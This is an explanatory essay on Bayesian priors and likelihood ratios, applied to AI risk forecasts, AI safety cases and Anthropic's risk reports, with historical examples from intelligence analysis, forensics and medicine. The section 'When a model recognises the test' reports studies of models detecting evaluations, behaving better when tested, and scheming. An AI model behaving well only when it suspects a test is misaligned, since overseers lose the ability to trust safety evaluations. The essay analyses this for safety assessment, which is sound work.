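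The last column treats the two groups' forecasts as rival hypotheses. The four results clearly aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models is behind all of them. Adding them up as if they were independent gives 6 bits in the experts' favour, but the real weight of the evidence is probably closer to that of one or two questions.

The experts may also have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect technology to advance quickly. On climate technology, where progress was slow, experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, so this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with the two groups' similar overall scores.

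The sceptics' view that the world changes slowly held up fairly well in the exercise as a general rule, but it failed for AI. Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving trends. This suggests that someone with a strong prior for slow change should keep it for most subjects but weaken it for AI capabilities. Todd's later comparison, mentioned above, also suggests this.

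The tournament's results don't support trusting the experts more on catastrophe as well, because the correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk the institute examined. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some forecasters who had excelled in Scott Alexander's 2023 contest, such as the group Samotsvety, gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. But the commenter acknowledged that this was a tiny sample and that people in the same community tend to share views.

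The participants' forecasts suggest why AI progress is such weak evidence about catastrophe. The median sceptic already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100. Raising that to 100%, while leaving the danger from such AI unchanged, would raise their risk of existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%, which is 0.15 bits of the 7.7-bit gap between the two groups. Participants had also said beforehand that some kinds of progress would hardly change their risk estimates. One example was AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, to which the sceptics gave a median probability of 20% and the concerned group 10%. The sceptics' median risk would be 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's would be 20% if it happened and 23.75% if it didn't. AI has since solved problems that few people in either group expected it to solve so soon.

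Faster progress could matter more to the sceptics if it led them to expect a bad outcome sooner. Their median forecast of a bad outcome is 7.6% before 2100 and 30% by 3023. If they came to expect all of that 30% risk before 2100, their odds for this century would rise about fivefold, or 2.4 bits. Benchmark scores alone are unlikely to persuade them, since their reasons for expecting a long delay concerned robotics, unfinished tasks and society's willingness to hold back.

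## Safety cases and the weight of test results

Test results matter more when the question is whether one AI model is safe to release. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Most safety cases conclude simply that the system is safe, so readers have to work out for themselves how confident to be and how much of that confidence comes from the tests.

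### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two sub-claims are that the system would not make attackers any better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

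Nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second sub-claim relies on a fast response. The hypothetical developer claims that it needs seven days in total: one to detect a new kind of attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the AI offline. This total assumes no delays between the steps, which the developer must state as a separate *side-claim*. The developer also points out that no past attack of a new kind did more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, and infers that an AI-enabled attack won't either. The reference class for this base rate contains only attacks from before such AI existed.

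The argument rests on evidence, which for the claim about taking the AI offline is a successful test of the emergency procedure. A *defeater* is any reason to doubt part of the argument, in this case evidence that the company would not follow the procedure under pressure. Staff would probably follow it in a drill whether or not executives would accept the cost of a real shutdown. If so, the successful drill has a Bayes factor close to 1.

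Looking for defeaters seems useful in practice. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, and 12 had used defeaters. One said the first attempt found about 25 problems that the team's earlier safety cases had missed.

Safety engineers disagree about whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence in a claim or only restore it. Either can follow from Bayes' rule, depending on whether the initial estimate accounted for undiscovered flaws. Suppose a claim is 95% likely if a certain defeater is false and 50% likely if it is true, and the defeater has a 10% chance of being true. Someone who hasn't thought of the defeater starts at 95%, should drop to 90.5% on noticing it, and should return to 95% on refuting it. If they had accounted for undiscovered flaws, they would have started below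 95% and would gain confidence from the search.

### How much the evidence adds

Barrett and colleagues warn that a claim may have a high probability because its prior was high, even if the evidence added little. They therefore compare the posterior with the prior, using measures from Assurance 2.0, a framework for building and checking safety cases. One measure, named after John Maynard Keynes, is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior to the prior. Another, named after Ellery Eells, is the posterior minus the prior. Barrett and colleagues call these measures of the "weight of evidence", but neither is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which also goes by that name.

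The difference matters for safety cases because their priors are often high. If a safe model always passes a test and a dangerous model passes it 20% of the time, a pass has a Bayes factor of 5 in favour of safety, or 2.3 bits, whatever the prior.

| Prior that the model is safe | Posterior after a pass | Keynes measure (bits) | Eells measure (points) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 1.84 | 26 | 5 |
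| 50% | 83% | 0.74 | 33 | 5 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 0.12 | 7.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.8 | 5 |

The Keynes and Eells measures correctly show that when someone starts at 99%, little of their final confidence comes from the test. But the test is the same in every row, and a reader could easily conclude from the bottom row that it was poor. The Keynes measure also depends on how the claim is worded. With a 90% prior for safety, it gives 0.12 bits for "the model is safe" and −2.2 bits for "the model is dangerous". The logarithm of the Bayes factor changes only in sign, from 2.3 bits to −2.3 bits.

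Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, the manifesto for the framework, come closer to the Bayes factor. They argue that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its opposite, and they give Good's log Bayes factor as the original measure. They also describe a popular alternative by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

(P(E|C) − P(E|not C)) ÷ (P(E|C) + P(E|not C))

With a Bayes factor of B, this equals (B − 1)/(B + 1), so the test in the table scores 0.67 in every row. Their example is a tool that judges whether software has passed its tests. Engineers checked the tool thoroughly against the previous version of the software, but some requirements have since changed. The old check would have gone just as well whether or not the tool can handle the new requirements, so it scores zero on them. AI developers face the same problem when they cite tests of an earlier model.

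Bloomfield and Rushby advise against assigning numbers to these measures in most cases, and prefer labels like "low" and "high". But when both a prior and a posterior are published, readers can calculate all of the measures from them.

### Confidence in a whole case

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of the seven-day argument to be 95% confident in its conclusion. The argument has seven parts: three pieces of evidence and four side-claims. If the parts are independent and all must hold, each needs a probability p such that p⁷ = 0.95, which is about 99.3%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about the parts, gives almost the same figure. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the conclusion look unlikely, as in Carlsmith's decomposition, but here the conclusion is that the system is safe.

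This makes careful cases look worse than careless ones, since spelling out another assumption can only lower the overall confidence. The parts are also unlikely to be independent. The same team, working from the same budget, might handle both detecting attacks and shutting the system down, so if one works well, the other probably does too.

The evidence needed to reach 99.3% confidence in one part depends on the prior. A developer who started at 90% needs a Bayes factor of about 15 (3.9 bits), while one who started at 50% needs 136 (7.1 bits).

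To obtain such probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, each playing an expert such as an economist or policy analyst. The panel's estimates were 19% for the chance that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, and between 62% and 73% for seven other defeaters. The method is repeatable, since answers varied by only about five percentage points between runs, but copies of one model share the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. The panel also reported only posteriors.

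Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom distrusted numbers like these. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five were unclear or had no opinion. Only two had used such a method on a real system. Some doubted that experts could turn complicated judgements into reliable inputs. Others feared that managers would trust a precise figure they should have questioned. The one supporter, who had also found the 25 problems, said that experts found it easier to react to a stated prior, even an arbitrary one, than to produce a final probability from nothing. This is encouraging for reporting priors and evidence separately, though an arbitrary prior may bias the experts' answers towards it.

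### When a model recognises the test

The 20% pass rate in the table assumed that a dangerous model would behave much as usual during the test. Suppose a developer gives a model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a safe model always passes. After a pass, the probability of danger is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 2.2%

A dangerous model that often recognises tests and behaves well in them might pass 80% of the time. A pass would then leave an 8.2% chance that the model is dangerous, and the weight of evidence would fall from 2.3 bits to 0.3.

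Running more tests may not help. The 80% pass rate among dangerous models could mean that three quarters of them recognise every test of this kind and always pass, while the rest pass 20% of the time. Ten passes would rule out nearly all of the second group and none of the first, so the probability of danger would still be about 7.7%. A developer who treated the ten tests as independent would wrongly calculate 1.2%. The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings.

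Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The models' scores would correctly rank a pair with one transcript of each kind between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. These results measure how well models can identify tests when asked, which may differ from what they notice during a task.

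Unprompted recognition seems to be less common. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous robot tasks, found suspicion of a test in models' visible reasoning in 19% of episodes that required a single reply and 6% of those in which the model controlled a simulated robot step by step. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models hardly ever mentioned being tested, but treats this as a lower bound because a model may notice without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a study that looked for signs of recognition inside a model and found them in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

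It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In one episode, a model suspected that refusing might be the correct answer, but decided that the testers probably wanted it to continue, and did so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which mention a test often behave more safely, while *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which mentioning a test made little difference.

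These studies don't provide the number needed for the calculation. A safe model that recognises a test and passes would have passed anyway, so recognition weakens the evidence only if it helps dangerous models pass. Nobody has a collection of naturally dangerous models on which to measure that effect. Researchers can train models to misbehave on purpose, but those may be easier to catch than models that became dangerous by accident. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining was reasonable when a pass could have a Bayes factor anywhere between 1 and 5.

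### Stating only part of the prior

The 10% prior in this example is also open to challenge, and a prior for a failure rate is even harder to defend, because a full prior must assign a probability to every possible rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that assessors usually choose a mathematically convenient curve, which adds assumptions they can't justify. Those assumptions matter most when testing has produced few failures or none.

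Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only the part of the prior they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a system meets its design target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least confidence in safety.

The case without failures is simple enough to derive. Let x be the chance of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − x)ⁿ. The assessor gives probability θ to x being at most ε, the design target, and wants to show that x is at most p, a looser limit. In the worst prior, all of θ sits at exactly ε, because a lower failure rate would make the clean record more likely and count more strongly for the system. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, because those are the unacceptable systems most likely to produce a clean record. Nothing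 sits between ε and p, where it would support the claim. Bayes' rule then gives

odds that x is at most p = θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − p))ⁿ

The first term is the prior odds and the second is the Bayes factor. When ε and p are small, the Bayes factor is close to e^(n(p − ε)), so the number of clean trials needed to reach confidence c is roughly

n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to driverless cars. They set p to the 2013 death rate for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the design target is one hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet the target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 476 million. A standard calculation that uses no prior gives 275 million, so an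 assessor's prior confidence can greatly reduce or increase the mileage required.

The same formula can give manageable numbers of test tasks for AI. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that an AI agent does something seriously harmful in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks, and starts with 50% confidence that the true rate is at most 1 in 100,000. About 3,000 tasks without a seriously harmful act would be enough, or about 750 if the developer started with 90% confidence.

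The developer still has to justify the 50%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use. If a driverless car has a simple back-up system that brings it to a safe stop, engineers can compare that system with earlier ones. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than any before them.

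The calculation is useless for rare catastrophes, even with a defensible starting point. If each trial is a year of worldwide AI use, and the aim is to show that the annual risk of catastrophe is at most 1 in 1,000, the 3,000 clean tasks become 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Testing also cannot support a limit stricter than the target, ε, however many trials are run. The assessor has not specified how probability is spread below ε, so the worst prior puts no probability below it.

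The method also assumes that a system fails as often in use as it does in trials. A model that recognises tests may fail less often in them than in use. The 3,000 clean tasks would then be evidence only about its failure rate in tests. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against a badly chosen prior, but not against misjudging what the tests measure.

### Priors in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's published risk reports separate a prior from later evidence, but they describe the prior in words rather than numbers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of misaligned AI actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made "Prior expectations" its first claim and the results of its alignment assessment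 its second. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers several kinds of catastrophe, used the same structure for sabotage.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, gives the reasoning in more detail. Its section on background expectations presents the evidence behind Anthropic's "prior estimates of misalignment risk". The main argument is that a new model is probably similar to earlier models that came from a similar process. Anthropic believes those earlier models could not have reliably hidden dangerous goals through so much use, and it saw no warning signs of any. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than previous releases. The section includes no probability, so a reader can't tell how much the prior rose.

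In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This usefully identifies a piece of evidence that raised METR's confidence, though METR does not say by how much.

Publishing a prior and a Bayes factor as two numbers could also mislead readers here, because both depend on how similar the new model is to past models. The February report lists this similarity as a reason both to expect a safe model and to trust Anthropic's automated evaluation and monitoring tools. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new model resembles its predecessors. If it does, it has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would pass the tests 20% of the time. If it doesn't, it has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and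 a dangerous model would pass 80% of the time. A safe model always passes.

The chance that a model is dangerous after passing the tests is 1.8%. Combining the average prior (2.9%) with the average pass rate for a dangerous model (26%) gives only 0.8%, because this calculation doesn't account for most of the danger coming from models unlike their predecessors, which the tests tend to miss. Reporting separate figures for models that are like and unlike their predecessors, as with the sudden and gradual routes to catastrophe, would avoid the error.

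Verbal ratings are also hard to compare over time. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. In August it raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Unlike the June correction, the August change reflected a new judgement, but the labels alone don't show how much the estimated risk rose. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, the change would be about 3.3 bits.

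The August report also raised the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic found a gap in a classifier that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If earlier reports had stated how much that classifier contributed to their conclusions, readers could have removed its contribution themselves, as Ben could with his faulty tests.

### Baseline risk and through-life evidence

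Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, put numbers on their starting point. They choose scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a company, and break each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. They first estimate these quantities for a world with little or no AI, relying heavily on base rates and past incidents. They then choose relevant benchmarks and ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Finally, they combine the estimates by simulation.

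For example, 50 groups might each attempt four attacks a year, with a 5% success rate and $1 million of damage per success. The baseline is $10 million of damage a year. If experts think an AI at a certain level would raise these figures to six attempts and a 10% success rate, the estimated annual damage becomes $30 million.

The baseline and the threefold increase compare expected damage in two scenarios, like the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress. They resemble a prior and a Bayes factor but are neither. The evidence is the benchmark result, which shows what level the AI has reached. An analyst who had given the AI a 30% chance of reaching the level at which damage triples would have expected 0.3 × $30 million + 0.7 × $10 million = $16 million of damage before seeing any result. A result that established that the AI had reached that level would raise the estimate to $30 million.

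Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to find where people disagree, and their method lets a critic dispute the success rate while accepting the number of attackers. To check whether experts examine such numbers, they sent 12 probabilities, three of them falsified, to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three false ones. One reviewer is a small sample, and cybersecurity has many past incidents to compare with. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control over AI has no such baseline. Their method therefore has the least evidence to start from on the risk that Rosenberg and colleagues' two camps disagree about most.

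Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases built by AI researchers treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems at the time of release, a standard that engineers in other industries would not accept. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design and manufacture, and its test results are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards before training, record what they did about each one, and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the system. They also criticise the template behind the cyberattack example for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

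*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that new safety practices for AI often conflict with established risk management. In Bayesian terms, a record of careful design would give assessors a better-supported prior before the final tests, as verified back-up systems do for driverless cars. Feakins and colleagues don't frame their approach in Bayesian terms, and they expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for AI. Their approach would give readers better reasons for a prior but would not specify its value.

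They also want developers to state the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all precautions, and to name who is responsible for accepting it. One of their examples is training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But *The Evaluation Differential* notes that this training also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests. If so, the residual risk in real use could be well above 1%, and a developer who accepted the measured figure would be accepting more risk than it knew.

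## What happened where priors and evidence were reported separately

Anthropic's risk reports describe a prior in words but give no number for it, so they can't show whether a number would help readers. Psychologists, intelligence analysts, forensic scientists and medical statisticians have gone further in separating priors from evidence, and some of them recorded the results.

### Letting a machine do the multiplying

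In the 1960s the American psychologist Ward Edwards suspected that people judge single pieces of evidence fairly well but combine them badly. In one of his experiments, students watched someone draw poker chips from a bag that was either 60% or 40% blue. When one colour led by 25 chips, the correct probability for the matching bag was above 99.99%, but the students put it at 80–90%. Edwards therefore proposed that people estimate only a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence, and that a computer multiply the ratios together.

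*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) compared this arrangement with three others in which people combined the evidence in their heads. An earlier report to the US Air Force, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966), gives the details. Thirty-four students spent about ten hours learning the history of an imaginary 1975. They then worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar stations, spies and satellites, and compared five possible wars with continued peace. Every scenario started at odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each war.

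| What the students gave after each report | Final odds when the machine reached 99:1 for war | Final odds when the machine reached 99:1 for peace |
|---|---|---|
| A likelihood ratio, which the machine multiplied in | 99:1 for war | 99:1 for peace |
| Updated odds | 4.0:1 for war | 11.9:1 for peace |
| An updated probability | 4.6:1 for war | 7.7:1 for peace |
| A fair price for insurance against war | 1.9:1 for war | 6.6:1 for peace |

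Moving from 5:1 for peace to 99:1 for war takes 9 bits of evidence. The students who updated a probability themselves moved half as much. All four groups largely agreed on whether each scenario favored war or peace, and the machine's final odds had a correlation of at least 0.85 with those of each other group.

The more extreme odds weren't necessarily better, because the wars were fictional and had no correct probability. Edwards accepted this and reported a smaller experiment by Lawrence Phillips in which the right answer could be calculated. In that experiment, multiplying the ratios gave roughly the right odds, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough, and they were far better than the odds people gave directly. But another group had tried the method on a complicated bombing problem in 1963 and found it slightly worse than direct estimates.

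The war scenarios also favoured the machine because the experimenters wrote the reports to be unrelated to each other, which made it valid to multiply the ratios. Sixty reports that each favour war by a factor of 1.1 multiply to 304. If each fact is described by three of the reports, the correct total is 6.7, and a cautious human would be closer to the truth than the machine. Evidence about AI often overlaps in this way, as the 2022 tournament's benchmark results did.

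Two practical findings have held up better than the main result. The experimenters first tried to estimate the probability of each report under each hypothesis, but gave up and asked for the ratio of the two probabilities instead. Irrelevant details in a report lower both probabilities but cancel out of their ratio. For example, a report that a diplomatic cake was decorated with candied edelweiss is less probable than one that mentions only candied flowers, whether or not war is coming.

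The other finding came from a follow-up with 11 of the students. Six could see the running odds while they judged each report, and five could not. Measured in bits, the final odds of those who could see them moved about 0.65 times as far as the final odds of those who could not. Edwards concluded that people who could see the odds partly chose their ratios to produce the odds they wanted. The groups were tiny, but AI forecasters who already know their posterior face the same temptation.

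Edwards gave everyone the same prior, so the experiment provides little evidence about disagreements over priors. He thought the choice of prior hardly mattered in a military system, where the many new reports would outweigh any reasonable prior within minutes.

### The CIA tries it

In 1967 the Office of Current Intelligence at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis, an exercise Zlotnick describes in *A Theorem for Prediction*. It started from January 1962, with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. Analysts then gave each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating. Signs of friction between Cuba and Moscow counted slightly against missiles, at 1 to 1.2. A Cuban's reported boast that Cuba would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases counted in favor of missiles, at 1.5 to 1, with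 a reliability of only 0.5.

The odds against missiles fell to 3 to 1 by mid-September and to evens by the first week of October. The evidence from January to October therefore had a combined Bayes factor of 10, or 3.3 bits. An analyst who had started at 100 to 1 against would have read exactly the same evidence and still been at 10 to 1 against, days before American photographs confirmed the missiles. (The analysts of 1967 also knew how the story ended, which may have made the evidence look stronger.)

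Few pieces of evidence could be multiplied together because most of the reporting covered the same few subjects. The CIA had more than 200 early reports of missiles from agents and refugees, and counting each one separately would have given a false impression of certainty. Zlotnick saw that the starting odds would often largely determine the answer. He suggested that an analyst in that position might do best to report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds since the starting date, which means publishing the Bayes factor without the posterior.

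Unlike a replay, the trial Fisk describes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* shows how analysts behave when they don't know the answer. It ran during a real scare. At the end of August 1969, six senior analysts from six CIA offices estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China in September. Their answers ran from 20% to 85%, a gap of 4.5 bits. Before the trial, such arguments went unresolved. One analyst would accuse another of ignoring crucial facts, the other would say that they had considered everything relevant, and nobody had a record to check.

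Each week the analysts listed the events that had influenced them. An organiser merged the lists, and every analyst then judged how probable each event was if an attack was coming and if it was not. They also estimated the probability that each event had happened, since some of them disputed the raw intelligence. The estimates showed that Analyst E took the Soviet premier Kosygin's visit to Peking in September as a powerful sign that there would be no war, while Analyst B considered it irrelevant. Fisk leaves open which of them judged better, but their supervisors could now ask them about the visit instead of arguing about the figures of 85% and 35%.

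Fisk called this an accounting system, and the analysts liked it. Two wrote that it showed them information and reasoning from other offices that they would otherwise have missed. This benefit came partly from the weekly exchange, which the CIA could have organised without any arithmetic.

The evidence that the method improved forecasts is much weaker. No war came, and the calculated probability of war stayed below the intuitive one throughout for every analyst except Analyst B, who had started at 85% and whose calculated probability stayed above. But any method that lowers people's estimates will look more accurate when there is no war. If intuition gives 20% and the calculation gives 10%, a month without war supports the calculation over intuition by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 to 0.8, or 0.17 bits.

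The CIA's Office of Political Research used the method for longer, in regular reports on Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet border and the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* explains that analysts in the Middle East series typically started by putting the chance of no major hostilities within 30 days at 70–95%. Most pieces of evidence barely changed their estimates. When Israel's finance minister described the economy as one of "war and scarcity", an analyst might judge the remark 99% likely if Israel was planning an attack and 80% likely if it wasn't. That would raise a 10% probability of attack to 12%.

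Schweitzer reports that disagreements that might have passed for unresolvable differences of opinion often turned out to be about what particular items meant. He also reports that when the published charts showed whose line was whose, a few analysts cheated by adjusting their ratios because they disliked where their estimate was heading. The office solved this by making the calculated lines anonymous and adding a separate chart where analysts could record their hunches under their own names. Edwards's students, who had no reputations at stake, had behaved much the same way when they could see the running odds.

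None of the wars the office was watching for broke out during that time, and Schweitzer thought the method's value as a predictor would remain unclear until one did. He also required that the outcomes be specific and not overlap, that the event produce warning signs, and that there be plenty of evidence. An AI catastrophe that gave little warning would fail at least two of these conditions.

Zlotnick's 1970 paper *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* lists ways that analysts' opinions of a hypothesis influenced likelihood ratios that were meant to exclude them. An analyst who doubted that Moscow would be foolish enough to send missiles to Cuba also doubted the refugees who said they had seen some. The hypothesis "no invasion" covered several possibilities, and once an analyst took it to mean severe pressure just short of invasion, troops at the border were no longer evidence for or against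 invasion.

President Kennedy's public warnings about missiles posed a different problem. He was more likely to issue them if missiles were on the way, but he meant them to keep the missiles away. In such cases, Zlotnick asked analysts to suppose that the odds had been even before the evidence arrived and to estimate the odds after it. With even prior odds, the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor. This method is useful, but it loses the intended separation between priors and evidence because the analyst is again judging the hypothesis directly.

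### Likelihood ratios in court

Courts have reason to separate priors from evidence, whether or not doing so improves accuracy, because a forensic scientist knows about glass or DNA, while the judge or jury decides whether the defendant is guilty. Suppose a stain at a crime scene matches the defendant and would match one unrelated person in a thousand, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. If the other evidence gives a 10% chance that the defendant left the stain, the match raises it to 99%. If the defendant is one of 10,000 people equally likely to have left it, the match raises the chance only to 9%. It is not the scientist's role to choose between those starting probabilities.

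This reasoning is now official guidance in much of Europe. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes the guideline, which has examiners compare how probable their findings are under competing hypotheses and express the result as a likelihood ratio. The Dutch institute had worked this way in all its departments since 2010. The guideline's central rule, quoted in slides from NIST, the US standards agency, is that examiners assess the value of the findings and give no opinion on the hypotheses themselves. The European network behind the guideline, ENFSI (2016), has more than 60 member laboratories and published a primer to explain the approach to lawyers. In the United States, SWGDAM (2025), a working group of DNA analysts, has issued its own rules for reporting likelihood ratios.

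The most prominent criticism came from two NIST statisticians. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, point out that under Bayes' rule jurors multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio, and that nothing in the theory justifies using the expert's ratio instead. The expert's ratio already depends on personal choices, such as which other sources of the evidence to consider, how likely each one is, and what shape of curve to fit to the data.

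Lund and Iyer show how much such choices matter with a case about broken glass. The evidence is the refractive index (how strongly the glass bends light) of ten fragments from a window and five from a suspect. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the expert needs to know how much the index varies within one window and between windows. Lund and Iyer used 49 measurements from a single window and 2,269 from different pieces of glass. They then tried many curves that passed a standard test of fit to the data, and these gave substantially different likelihood ratios.

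The second example, with simulated fingerprints, is closer to the problem of unprecedented events. A computer scored the similarity of 100,000 pairs of prints from different fingers, and no pair scored above 36. Suppose a real comparison scores 37. The denominator of the ratio is then the probability of a score that has never occurred between different fingers. The data suggest that scores above 36 occur in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such pairs, but they can't be used to tell whether the true figure is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The expert has to get the probability from an assumed curve, so the evidence that looks strongest can also depend most on assumptions.

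Lund and Iyer want experts who report a ratio to publish the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions would produce, arranged from the strictest assumptions to the loosest. A party in an Australian case cited their argument 11 days after it appeared, and because the practical stakes were high, a reply came quickly. In *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) call the objection a straw man. They say nobody has ever told jurors to adopt an expert's ratio without question. In their account, the expert explains where the number comes from, the other side's lawyer challenges it, and the jury accepts, rejects or adjusts it.

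The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both accept that the ratio is a judgement, that the court must form its own, and that it helps to test how far the ratio depends on assumptions. They disagree about whether there is a true ratio from which the expert's could deviate. Gittelson and colleagues say there isn't, because a ratio describes what somebody knows. Lund and Iyer mainly care whether a juror who examined the same evidence would reach a similar ratio, and a range is more informative about that than a single number.

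This assumes that jurors can use a likelihood ratio once they have it. Gittelson and colleagues think jurors are very unlikely to reason explicitly in prior and posterior odds. Many laboratories translate the ratio into a phrase like "moderate support", which jurors can't multiply by their prior odds. Phrases can also backfire. In experiments that the psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues published in 2013, people who heard that a finding offered weak support for the prosecution tended to become *less* convinced of guilt, presumably because they had expected something stronger. Researchers still haven't established which way of presenting a likelihood ratio people understand best.

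The forensic model is harder to apply to AI catastrophe, even though every crime is also a one-off event. The evidence in a criminal case is of a kind that can be studied across many cases. Laboratories can measure glass from thousands of windows and test their examiners on fingerprints whose source they know. Nobody can collect a thousand worlds that were heading for an AI catastrophe and count in how many of them a model lied in a test.

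### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors in medicine

In 1994 the medical statisticians David Spiegelhalter, Laurence Freedman and Mahesh Parmar proposed publishing a result under several priors instead of leaving the prior to the reader. A *sceptical prior* is centred on the treatment having no effect, with only a small chance (say 5%) that it works as well as its developers hope. An *enthusiastic prior* is centred on the hoped-for benefit, with a 5% chance that the treatment does nothing or does harm. Doctors should adopt the treatment only if a good result would convince someone who holds the sceptical prior, and abandon it only if a bad result would convince someone who holds the enthusiastic one.

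In a 1992 Scottish trial known as GREAT, family doctors gave some heart attack patients a clot-dissolving drug at home, while other patients received it later in hospital. Within three months, 13 of the 163 patients treated at home had died, compared with 23 of the 148 treated in hospital. The odds of death were 13/150 in the first group and 23/125 in the second. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 0.47, so early treatment seemed to roughly halve the odds of dying. The 95% interval ran from 0.23 to 0.97, just below the ratio of 1 that would mean no effect.

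For illustration, suppose that enthusiasts had hoped for an odds ratio of 0.6. On a logarithmic scale, both priors are then bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the trial result is one with a standard deviation of 0.37. Each posterior is the average of a prior and the trial result, weighted by precision (one over the standard deviation squared).

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
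| Central odds ratio before the trial | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Chance of any benefit before the trial | 50% | 95% |
| Central odds ratio after the trial | 0.73 | 0.54 |
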